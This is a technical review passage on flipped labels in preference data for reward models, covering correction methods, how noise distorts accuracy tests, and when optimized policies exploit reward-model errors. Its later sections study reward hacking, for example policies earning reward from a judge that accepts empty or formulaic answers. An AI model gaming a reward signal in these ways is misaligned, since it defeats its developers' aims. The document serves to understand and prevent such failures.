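Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate how likely each one is to be wrong. A labeler that is unsure about a pair can produce the same labels as one that is sure but often makes mistakes on it. Methods that let the error rate vary from label to label therefore need an extra assumption or extra data.

Xu and colleagues assume that a few measurable features determine the flip rate. Their method, FA-DPO, includes flips in the prediction but gives each pair its own ε, which a small logistic regression (the flip model) estimates. Its inputs are the length of the responses, how probable their wording is under the policy, and the scores that the policy implies for them. After a warm-up that uses the partly trained policy to fit the flip model, training alternates between the two.

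When 40% of UltraFeedback's training labels were reversed unevenly, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly. Ordinary DPO reached 51.9% and the unbiased loss with a single flip rate reached 47.7%, both close to guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 78.9% with FA-DPO, 65.0% with ordinary DPO and 64.0% with the single-rate loss. The single-rate loss did help the smaller model when only 10% of labels were reversed, raising its accuracy from 61.8% to 65.9%.

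These gains are probably larger than a builder would see in practice. Xu and colleagues used a logistic model built on the same features to compute each pair's flip probability, then reversed the label of every pair at 80% or above. They made the test harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features, but the flips still followed the kind of rule that the method is designed to detect.

The features also don't include which response the label favors. FA-DPO can therefore learn that labels are less reliable when two responses differ greatly in length, but not that they are less reliable when they favor the longer response, which is the pattern a labeler's bias toward length would produce.

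CleanRM trains on ratings of individual responses, such as good or bad. It needs a small set of ratings known to be correct, rather than a fixed list of features. This set was 5% of the training data in the main experiments. One small network estimates two flip rates for each response, from good to bad and from bad to good, and adjusts them until the corrected ratings resemble the known correct ones for similar responses. A second network then learns the rewards using the unbiased loss with those estimates.

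Pan and colleagues measured how much each part contributes. They made some ratings more likely to be flipped than others and tested the reward model on clean ratings. The score is the share of the variation in the clean ratings that the reward model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
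| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Unbiased loss, one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate flip rates, included in the prediction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Separate flip rates, unbiased loss (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using separate flip rates instead of a single one improved the results on all three datasets. Part of that gain comes from the clean ratings, which supply information that the noisy ones lack, but other methods with access to clean ratings did less well. The best of them scored 0.291 on HelpSteer. The policy trained on these rewards also improved. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.665 without any correction.

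CleanRM could also reduce some systematic errors if people supply the clean ratings. For example, if the labeler overrates long responses 30% of the time, the clean ratings will reveal it. But the correction requires the two flip rates for a response to add up to less than 100%, so it cannot handle a kind of response whose ratings are always reversed. CleanRM also does not yet support comparisons, so a builder with pairwise labels would have to adapt it.

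### Reversing or down-weighting individual labels

A builder can look for the labels that are probably wrong rather than estimate flip rates. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels in different random orders and averaged their margins for each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favored the response labeled as rejected.

On held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs whose labels the ten models supported most strongly, 54.4% of pairs with an average margin near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the training pairs with the lowest margins did worse than guessing, but reversing those labels made them useful. Policies trained on the corrected rewards responded much better to harmful prompts, but only slightly better to ordinary ones.

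Wang and colleagues add that reversing or smoothing labels helps only if the builder can accurately identify the noisy ones. Ten models trained on the same labels will share any systematic error in them. If most labels favor long responses, a correct label for a short response can look like a mistake, and reversing it would strengthen the bias.

An earlier method from Pan and colleagues, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses. It uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. One set pairs the responses with their labels, and the other pairs them with the model's predicted ratings. Two points differ more if their responses differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree. A label that conflicts with the predictions for all similar responses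 therefore has no close match. The method matches only a fixed share of the data and ignores the rest in that training step.

SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error on clean ratings from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The trained policies improved less. The HarmBench score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 0.727 to 0.745. The best share to match is roughly one minus the noise rate, so a builder still needs to estimate that rate. The method also assumes that correct labels agree with those of similar responses, which may not hold when the noise has a systematic pattern, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a labeler that overrates all long responses gives similar wrong ratings to similar responses, and those ratings would pass the filter.

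Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives every label a weight between 0 and 1, the probability that the label is correct. A weight of one half gives the label no effect, and a weight of zero reverses it. The method first trains a policy with ordinary DPO, keeping every weight at 1. It then lowers the weights of labels that the policy clearly contradicts, retrains and repeats. A penalty on lowering the weights keeps most of them at exactly 1.

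In the test on UltraFeedback, RW-DPO did better than ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. Its win rate was 52.8% with no labels reversed, and 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% with 10%, 20% and 30% reversed. Finding the reversed labels was probably not the main reason, because RW-DPO lowered the weights of only about 30% of them, along with 11 to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO, another recent method, had equally high win rates even though it spread its corrections over reversed and correct labels alike. Both methods may mainly keep the policy from fitting its training labels too closely, which could help even when no labels are reversed because the original UltraFeedback labels contain errors.

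No method could have found all the flips. Luo and colleagues proved that finding every flip from one label per pair requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, reaching around 10 for 20,000 labels.

Their simulations show more precisely which flips the method can correct. Each simulated preference depends on a weighted sum of features. The researchers measured the angle between the learned weights and the true ones; a smaller angle is better.

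| Labels reversed | Ordinary loss | RW-DPO | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40%, at random | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| 10 to 40%, depending on an irrelevant feature | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |
| 5 to 10%, only on clear-cut pairs | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.078 |

When the flips fell only on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO found 95% of them and removed most of the error. With random flips, it brought the overall size of the weights closer to the true value but hardly changed their direction, so the relative importance of the features stayed about as wrong as before. Flips that depended on an irrelevant feature did the most damage, and RW-DPO repaired little of it. The method relies on its first policy pointing in roughly the right direction, and flips tied to a feature can push that policy the wrong way from the start.

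## Testing the reward model before optimizing against it

Builders usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of pairs in which it gives the labeled winner the higher score. This is easy because the builder only has to set some labels aside. But the held-out labels contain flips too, and the pairs cover only the kinds of responses the policy wrote before optimization.

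### Accuracy measured on noisy labels

Suppose a reward model ranks a share a of pairs correctly, and the test labels have a uniform flip rate of ε. The model agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = (1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a)

At a flip rate of 25%, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. Even a perfect model scores only 75%, because it disagrees with every flipped label. A model can score higher only by luck or by predicting the labeler's errors.

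| True accuracy | Measured at ε = 10% | Measured at ε = 25% | Measured at ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 55% | 52% |
| 75% | 70% | 62.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| 100% | 90% | 75% | 60% |

Flips also multiply the difference between two models by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 25%, a 6-point lead in true accuracy looks like a 3-point lead. A builder who knows the flip rate can undo the effect by solving for a:

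a = (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This correction also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 test pairs and a flip rate of 25%, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of 2.8 points, which grows to 5.7 points when the accuracy is corrected to 90%. With 1,000 clean labels the margin would be 1.9 points, and matching that would take about 9,300 noisy labels. The corrected accuracy also depends heavily on the assumed flip rate. A measured 70% becomes 83% if the builder assumes a flip rate of 20%, and 100% if the builder assumes 30%.

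The formula assumes that flips are unrelated to the reward model's own mistakes. Suppose the labeler chooses at random on a fifth of the pairs, such as near ties, and is right on the rest. The average flip rate is then 10%, and the formula gives the model's accuracy on the other four fifths. That is often more useful than its accuracy on all pairs, but it overstates overall accuracy if the model also does worse on the near ties.

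Systematic errors are a bigger problem. Suppose the labeler wrongly prefers the longer response on 5% of pairs and also flips 10% of its labels at random. Repeated labeling reveals only the random flips, so the builder sets ε to 10%. A reward model that has copied all the labeler's preferences agrees with 90% of the labels, which the formula corrects to 100%. A model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with only 86%. A builder who chooses by measured accuracy would therefore pick the model with the length bias, and a larger test set from the same labeler would make that outcome more likely.

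### A more accurate reward model with a worse policy

Testing the reward model on human labels isn't conclusive either. Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies that differed only in the prompt given to the AI labeler. One prompt asked which summary was better, while the other defined several criteria and asked for reasoning first.

| Labeler's prompt | Labels that agree with people | Reward model's accuracy on human labels | Policy's win rate against the starting model |
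|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% |

In a direct comparison, human evaluators preferred summaries from the detailed-prompt policy 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length, even though that policy was trained against the less accurate reward model.

Uniform flips in the human labels can't explain this, because they shrink the difference between two models without reversing it. If annotators flip about 15% of labels, as their agreement with one another suggests, the true gap between the reward models is 5.3 points rather than 3.7. Chance differences between training runs could still explain the result, since the experiment compared only two policies. The 59% is statistically significant, but that only rules out luck in the evaluators' choices. Lee and colleagues call for more experiments before drawing general conclusions.

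Their comparison of human and AI feedback shows a similar mismatch. On harmlessness, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained on AI labels (72.1% compared with 69.7%), but evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy. The test labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so the human-trained model may have scored higher partly because it reproduced the annotators' habits.

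### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Several larger studies have measured how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant to flipped labels. The researchers trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the training labels for each, and used each model in turn as the gold reward for the other nine.

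In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark in which the reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They compared scores on this benchmark with policies' results on tasks such as mathematics and coding. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out reasons before giving a verdict.

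| Study | Reward models | Correlation with best-of-n results | Correlation with reinforcement learning results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, differing in flip rate | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for reinforcement learning | 0.87 | Little gain above a benchmark score of about 50 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, with widely varying benchmark scores | Not tested | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
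| *R-Align* | Generative models | Not tested | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well, probably because best-of-n only selects among responses that the starting policy generates. Whether accuracy predicts reinforcement learning results is much less certain. Wen and colleagues also report a Kendall rank correlation of 0.47 for reinforcement learning, which means that the more accurate of two reward models produced the better policy about 73% of the time. A reversal like the one in the summarization experiment should therefore occur in roughly one in four comparisons, even when the reward models differ only in their labels.

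The low correlations in *R-Align* are partly due to the narrow range of the models' accuracies, which all lay between 73% and 76% on one benchmark. A score that also checked the models' reasons correlated with policy performance at 0.92 or above. The comparison included models that the researchers had trained to give better reasons, so the score may work less well on other models. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones.

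Shang and colleagues explain why some ranking errors do no harm. Reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. If the reward model misranks two poor responses but scores both below that average, neither becomes more likely. Errors can even help, as one simulation showed. The best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but much more common response had 0.8, and all others had −1. With correct rewards, the policy first converged on the mediocre response and took a long time to move away from it. When the researchers incorrectly scored that response at −1, the policy converged directly on the best one.

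One proposed version of accuracy ignores a misranking if the rejected response scores below the average for the policy's responses. It usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with policy quality also stayed below 0.4.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the margins. According to Shang and colleagues' summary, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when the reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores. Because flips shrink margins, they can slow learning even when accuracy hardly changes.

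Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. They advise builders to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the model their policy starts from.

### Accuracy on responses the policy has yet to write

A reward model can also do well on a held-out test because the test lacks the kinds of responses the policy will later produce. Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using simulated control tasks where the true reward is a known formula. In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. A reward model trained on 52,326 error-free comparisons ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded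 in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In most of the recorded movements, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to favor movement in that direction, so the robot kept going past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues then trained on labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, about 3% of which were wrong. They measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent.

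| Training labels | Distance from the true reward on training states | Distance on states the optimized policy reached |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

On the training states, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from error-free labels, but it was further away on the states that the policy reached. A test on the training states would therefore have favored the reward learned from noisy labels. It may have done better there because Bradley-Terry labels carry information about the size of each margin, which error-free labels lack.

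These figures are averages of three runs on a single task, with networks far smaller than a language model. They also don't apply directly to uniform flips. Tien and colleagues tested several kinds of noise, including a 10% uniform flip rate, and report that noise generally left test accuracy high while policies got much worse. But they give the distances only for the Bradley-Terry noise, which also led the policy further from the training data in three of four comparisons.

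### Clean held-out labels

To find errors that the labeler repeats, a builder needs test labels from a better source, such as several careful people who judge each pair independently. The test set can be small. With 400 clean labels, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

A reward model can score well on a general test set and still have a specific bias. If 5% of the pairs match a good short response against a bad long one, a model that gets all of those wrong loses only 5 percentage points of accuracy. On a separate set containing only such pairs, it would score 0%. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, built one set of 2,629 pairs in which the better response was concise, and another of only 171 pairs in which the better response was helpful without flattering the user.

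They also used these sets to trace the reward model's errors to individual training labels, by estimating how much each label increased the model's loss on the clean pairs. When they applied this method to the original labels in HH-RLHF, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. A targeted set can therefore help a builder find the labels behind a bias, but only if the builder already suspects that bias.

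Builders can also use clean labels to detect shrunken margins, by comparing the reward model's predicted probabilities with actual choices. For example, if the model predicts a 68% preference on pairs where clean labels favor the same response 73% of the time, its margins are too small. This check is mainly useful for setting the KL penalty. Wen and colleagues found that calibration error hardly correlated with policy quality, but they tested best-of-n, which ignores the size of the scores, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

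Ranking more than two responses per prompt makes the test slightly more informative. In the same study, going from two responses to five raised the test's correlation with reinforcement learning results from 0.64 to 0.67. When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons annotators made, extra responses helped predict best-of-n results but didn't clearly help predict reinforcement learning results.

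### Pairs from a partly optimized policy

Clean labels on the starting policy's responses provide little information about what the policy will write later. A builder can get some responses like these early by running a short optimization, or by sampling 64 responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. People can then compare them with responses from the starting policy.

The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. If the optimized responses score 2 points higher, they should win 88% of comparisons. If they win only 60%, the reward model overrates them. Uniform label flips alone would have the opposite effect, because they shrink the score differences and make the predicted win rate too low. A win rate below the prediction therefore points to errors that the optimization has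 selected for.

Test responses drawn from the policy's model before it is optimized are less useful. Wen and colleagues found that using them did not consistently improve predictions, and that the quality of the responses mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the reward model's accuracy was most informative on pairs where the preferred response was among the best and the rejected one was average. A partly optimized policy should produce more such pairs.

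This test detects only errors the policy has already reached, so the builder should repeat it as optimization continues. In an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the reward model's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. A check at step 320 would have missed this decline.

A second reward model can replace some of the human judgments. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) describe an HH-RLHF experiment with two reward models trained on separate parts of the data, one used to train the policy and the other to measure the result. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this gap probably understated the problem, because both reward models started from language models trained on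 the same text.

### Retraining on a fresh draw of labels

Training a second reward model on new labels shows which of the first model's scores depend on chance. The AI labeler judges the same pairs again, with a new random order and a newly drawn principle. The builder trains the second model on these labels and compares how the two models score the same responses. If the difference in score between two responses changes a lot from one model to the other, it depends on which labels happened to be flipped, and more labels on similar responses should help.

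It works better to compare reward models by their margins, the differences between their scores for two responses to the same prompt, than by their raw scores. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, so two models' scores can differ by a harmless offset. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that their scores for the same response typically differed by about 2 points, but part of that spread may be such an offset.

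The test also needs a control, because reward models trained on the same labels still differ. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. Within each group of 25, accuracy on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. Yet on summarization and helpfulness, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

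A builder should therefore retrain once on the old labels with a new seed and once on the new labels with another new seed. Suppose margins typically change by 0.6 in the first case and by 1.0 in the second. If the seed and the labels affect margins independently, the squares of their effects add, so the new labels account for 1.0² − 0.6² = 0.64, or 64% of the squared change. Retraining on unchanged labels with a new seed would also show how much of the reordering Wu saw with 10% of labels reversed was ordinary variation between runs.

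A builder can also use retraining to estimate how much of an apparent gain is luck. The builder uses the original reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, then scores that response with the retrained one. If it scores 3 points above average on the original model but only 2 on the retrained one, about a third of the gain came from chance errors. Eisenstein and colleagues made this kind of comparison between models with different seeds, and the chosen responses consistently scored lower on the other models.

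The two reward models can agree and still be wrong, because uniform label flips shrink the margins equally in both and a systematic error in the labeler appears in both. A labeler that always outputs its most probable verdict may also repeat an isolated mistake every time it sees the same pair, so labeling new pairs is a stricter test than relabeling old ones. Even with new pairs, comparing the models doesn't reveal errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a wordy reply that failed to answer the user but received a high score from every reward model in the group.

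## Judging whether the policy will exploit the errors that remain

Averaging makes a reward model accurate on typical responses, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor the responses with the highest scores. A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Flipped labels that average out over most of a dataset can therefore still harm the policy if they leave large errors on a few kinds of response that the policy can write.

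### How selection picks out errors

We can split a reward model's score into two parts:

score = c × true reward + error

The constant c is below 1 when flipped labels have shrunk the margins, and the error is everything the shrunken true reward doesn't explain. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly splits an AI judge's score into the gold reward, a bias and random noise, and describes reward hacking as optimization pressure that builds up on the bias.

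Suppose that the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution, and that the errors do too and are unrelated to the true rewards. With a perfect reward model, the best of 1,000 responses is on average 3.24 standard deviations better than a typical one. With errors,

gain = 3.24 / √(1 + s²)

where s is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the shrunken true rewards. Errors half as large as the reward's spread reduce the gain to 2.90, and errors equally large reduce it to 2.29. Shrinkage makes the same errors relatively larger. A flip rate of 25% roughly halves small margins, which would double s and take the gain from 2.90 to 2.29. But the gain never becomes negative, and drawing more responses always increases it.

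Rare, large errors have a different effect. Suppose the reward model is exact except on one kind of response, which the policy writes one time in 1,000. These responses are one standard deviation worse than average, but the reward model scores them above all others. The table gives the average gain in true reward, in standard deviations.

| Responses per prompt | No errors | Normal errors, half the reward's spread | Normal errors, equal to the reward's spread | One response in 1,000 badly overrated |
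|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 2.29 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.44 | 2.72 | −1.00 |

With the rare error, the gain peaks at around n = 100 responses and then falls, because a larger draw is more likely to contain an overrated response. This reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the one with normally distributed errors as widely spread as the reward itself. Choosing between them by accuracy would therefore select the one that does much worse at n = 1,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, 2025) proves that best-of-n can be optimal with the right n if the policy covers good responses well enough, but is vulnerable to reward hacking when n is large.

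In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result about keeping only the responses that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the errors are independent of the true reward and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, the average true reward keeps growing for as long as better responses exist. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and much more so than the true reward, the average falls back to what it would be without selection, because nearly every response above the threshold is there because of its error.

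Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for high-scoring strings of text and found only ones that the chat model would almost never write. This is encouraging, but they think real errors probably do depend on quality. Sampling can also miss rare problems. If a kind of response makes up one in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 has an 85% chance of containing none.

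Even normally distributed scores can lead to a reversal if the errors are larger on bad responses than on good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied questions with correct and incorrect answers. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones have a wider spread of scores, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. The highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

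n = exp(gap² / (2 × difference in spread²))

where the gap is the difference between the two average scores. With a gap of 1 and spreads of 1.0 and 1.2, this happens at about 270,000 responses, far more than anyone would draw. If the spreads come from the reward model's own errors, flips shrink the gap and leave the spreads in place. A 10% flip rate would reduce the gap to about 0.8 and the crossover to 3,000 responses, and a 25% flip rate would reduce them to 0.5 and 23. The formula is only approximate, especially for small n, but it shows that moderate shrinkage can make a harmless error reachable.

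### Thin coverage

Flipped labels cause large errors mainly on kinds of response that the dataset rarely compares. Suppose a dataset contains 20 poor kinds of response, such as answers in an odd format, and each appears in a single comparison with a good response. The labeler always prefers the good response, but 10% of labels are flipped at random. On average, two of the 20 poor kinds will be labeled as better than the good response, and the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A reward model that learns about each kind separately will score the mislabeled kinds above good responses. One such error is enough for a policy that maximizes the score to exploit, even though 90% of the labels are correct.

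| Comparisons per kind | Chance that most labels on one kind are wrong | Chance for at least one of 20 kinds | Chance for at least one of 200 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 43% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16% | 82% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2% | 16% |

The number of rare kinds of response therefore matters as much as the number of labels on each. Collecting more data of the same sort helps less than the table suggests, because a larger dataset also adds new kinds of response, each of which starts with a single comparison.

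*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) works through an even smaller case, with three options. The first has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons determine the margin between the first two options to within about 0.14 points but give no information about the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so full training raises the score without limit. A policy that maximizes this learned reward then always chooses the third option and receives a true reward of 0.

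In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) proved a similar result for DPO and several related methods, with rewards between 0 and 1 and limits on how strongly the policy can prefer one option. They constructed cases with three options in which good options make up more than half of the data, yet one comparison involving a bad option is enough to mislead the policy. The trained policy has at least a 9.9% chance of earning over 0.15 less than the best available policy, and a larger dataset doesn't lower that chance. The 9.9% is the product of two probabilities: about 37% that a very rare option appears exactly once in the data, and about 27% that it then wins against an option one point better.

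Ordinary variation between labels can produce both results without any flips. Flipping 10% of the labels would raise the 27% only to 32%. Flips have a larger effect with an AI labeler that always gives its most probable verdict. Its labels contain no ordinary variation, so flipping 10% of them raises the chance of a wrong label on a clear-cut pair from zero to 10%.

Stopping training early limits this damage. Zhu and colleagues showed that, after one training step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example, the good option has about 460 more wins than losses, while the third option can have at most one more, so a lucky win doesn't put the third option ahead. The same rule undervalues good responses that rarely appear in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian describe a related problem, in which a good option loses its few comparisons by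 chance and training worsens a policy that already favored that option.

Tests on language models support the argument about thin coverage. Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model for four passes over the same comparisons didn't change the gold score of the optimized responses, but one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models on labels drawn at random from a gold model's preferences. Policies trained on the ordinary reward models overoptimized within a few thousand steps. When they moved each label toward the reward model's own prediction after every pass, which mainly weakens labels on rarely seen responses, the gold reward kept growing. Zhu and colleagues attribute overoptimization to variance in the labels but add that bias, which an experiment with a gold model can't detect, may also contribute.

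Coste and colleagues provide more direct evidence that policies exploit chance errors. They trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, optimized a policy against the average score, and tracked the variance among the five scores. When no labels were flipped, the variance almost tripled during policy training. When 25% were flipped, it started much higher and still grew to about 2.5 times its initial value. In both cases, the policy moved toward responses whose scores depended more on the reward model's random seed.

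More preference data doesn't always help. Tien and colleagues found that adding noisy preference data appeared to have a negative effect in their control tasks. If a larger dataset still doesn't cover the situations that the optimized policy reaches, the extra comparisons strengthen whatever misleading pattern the reward model has already found.

### Which errors a policy finds

If an AI labeler scored the policy's responses directly during training and made a fresh random error on 10% of them, the policy could not exploit the errors, because they would be equally likely on good and bad responses. A reward model turns random errors into fixed ones. The labeler makes each error once, and training stores it in the reward model's weights. The policy then receives the same undeserved reward whenever it writes the kind of response that the labeler wrongly preferred.

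In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how policies discover errors that stay fixed. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. Some of the judges accepted certain empty or formulaic answers as correct. For each of 14 kinds of such answer, the researchers multiplied how often the policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited the judge's errors in 12 of the main runs, and each time it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted which kind would be exploited first in only six of those runs.

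An error that the policy never encounters is therefore harmless, at least for a while. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses were of any of the 14 kinds, and the policy exploited none of them within 300 training steps unless the researchers first added such answers to its fine-tuning data. In the main runs, the policy learned to exploit a kind only if it earned at least 1.9 rewards per step at the start, out of 256 responses. An error on one response in 1,000 would earn only about 0.3 rewards per step, so reinforcement learning might miss it in a short run, while best-of-10,000 sampling would almost always find it. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where the policy seldom earned rewards legitimately and an accepted empty answer therefore had more influence on training.

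It also matters how many prompts an error affects. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes exploits tied to one particular answer, which don't spread beyond the training set, from exploits tied to a form of answer, which do. A flipped label that the reward model has memorized for one prompt resembles the first kind and can raise the reward only on that prompt. But if a few flipped labels lead the reward model to overrate a format, the policy can use that format on every prompt.

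Errors near the top of the score range do the most harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives this from the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which a response's probability grows exponentially with its score. It concludes that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks high-quality responses accurately, even if it makes mistakes on poor ones. Shang and colleagues add that a bad response can also do harm if its score lies between the policy's average and the score of the best response, because the policy can stall near it and improve more slowly.

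### AlpacaFarm's evidence on random flips

The experiment that most directly links flips to overoptimization comes from Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator in which language models take the place of human annotators. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write two responses to each of 10,000 other instructions. Three sources then labeled the pairs:

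- Human crowd workers.
- A pool of 13 simulated annotators built from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, with varied prompts. The researchers also flipped 25% of the pool's labels at random.
- GPT-4 with a single prompt and no added flips.

The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it using best-of-n, PPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm), and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n responses. They measured success by how often the optimized responses won comparisons against Davinci003's.

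With both human labels and noisy simulated labels, win rates under best-of-n and PPO rose and then fell as optimization continued, while expert iteration leveled off. PPO typically peaked after 40 to 80 steps. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) interprets the results with 25% of labels flipped as showing that best-of-n gets worse beyond 16 responses. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, all three methods kept improving, and best-of-n was still improving at 1,024 responses.

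Dubois and colleagues also separated the effect of the added flips from that of the variety of annotators. They compared best-of-n results for the pool and for the single prompt, each with and without added flips. Neither set of labels produced overoptimization without the flips, so they attribute most of the effect to the flips.

They then had people judge several of the trained policies against Davinci003.

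| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Before preference training | 44% |
| PPO, simulated pool with 25% flips | 43% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 7-point difference between the two kinds of simulated label is unlikely to be due to chance in the evaluation, though the difference between 43% and 44% could easily be. Training on the noisy labels therefore produced no measurable benefit for people, although the policy had trained for only 40 steps, around the point where performance usually peaked.

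### Other explanations for the AlpacaFarm result

The flips may not have caused the 43%. In AlpacaFarm's main comparison, PPO on the noisy labels raised the policy's win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when the 13 simulated annotators judged the results without added flips. The reward model had therefore learned much of what the pool preferred despite the flips, but people didn't share those preferences closely enough to see an improvement. A systematic difference between the pool and people can explain this result, which random flips can't. The GPT-4 labels differ from the pool's in both preferences and consistency, so the 7-point difference may reflect both.

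The labels without added flips were also far from consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a new label contradicted the majority of three others. If uniform flips caused all the contradictions, their results would imply the following flip rates.

| Labels | Contradicted the majority | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% | 8% |
| Simulated pool, no added flips | 26% | 20% |
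| Human crowd workers | 35% | 27% |
| Simulated pool, 25% flips | 43% | 35% |

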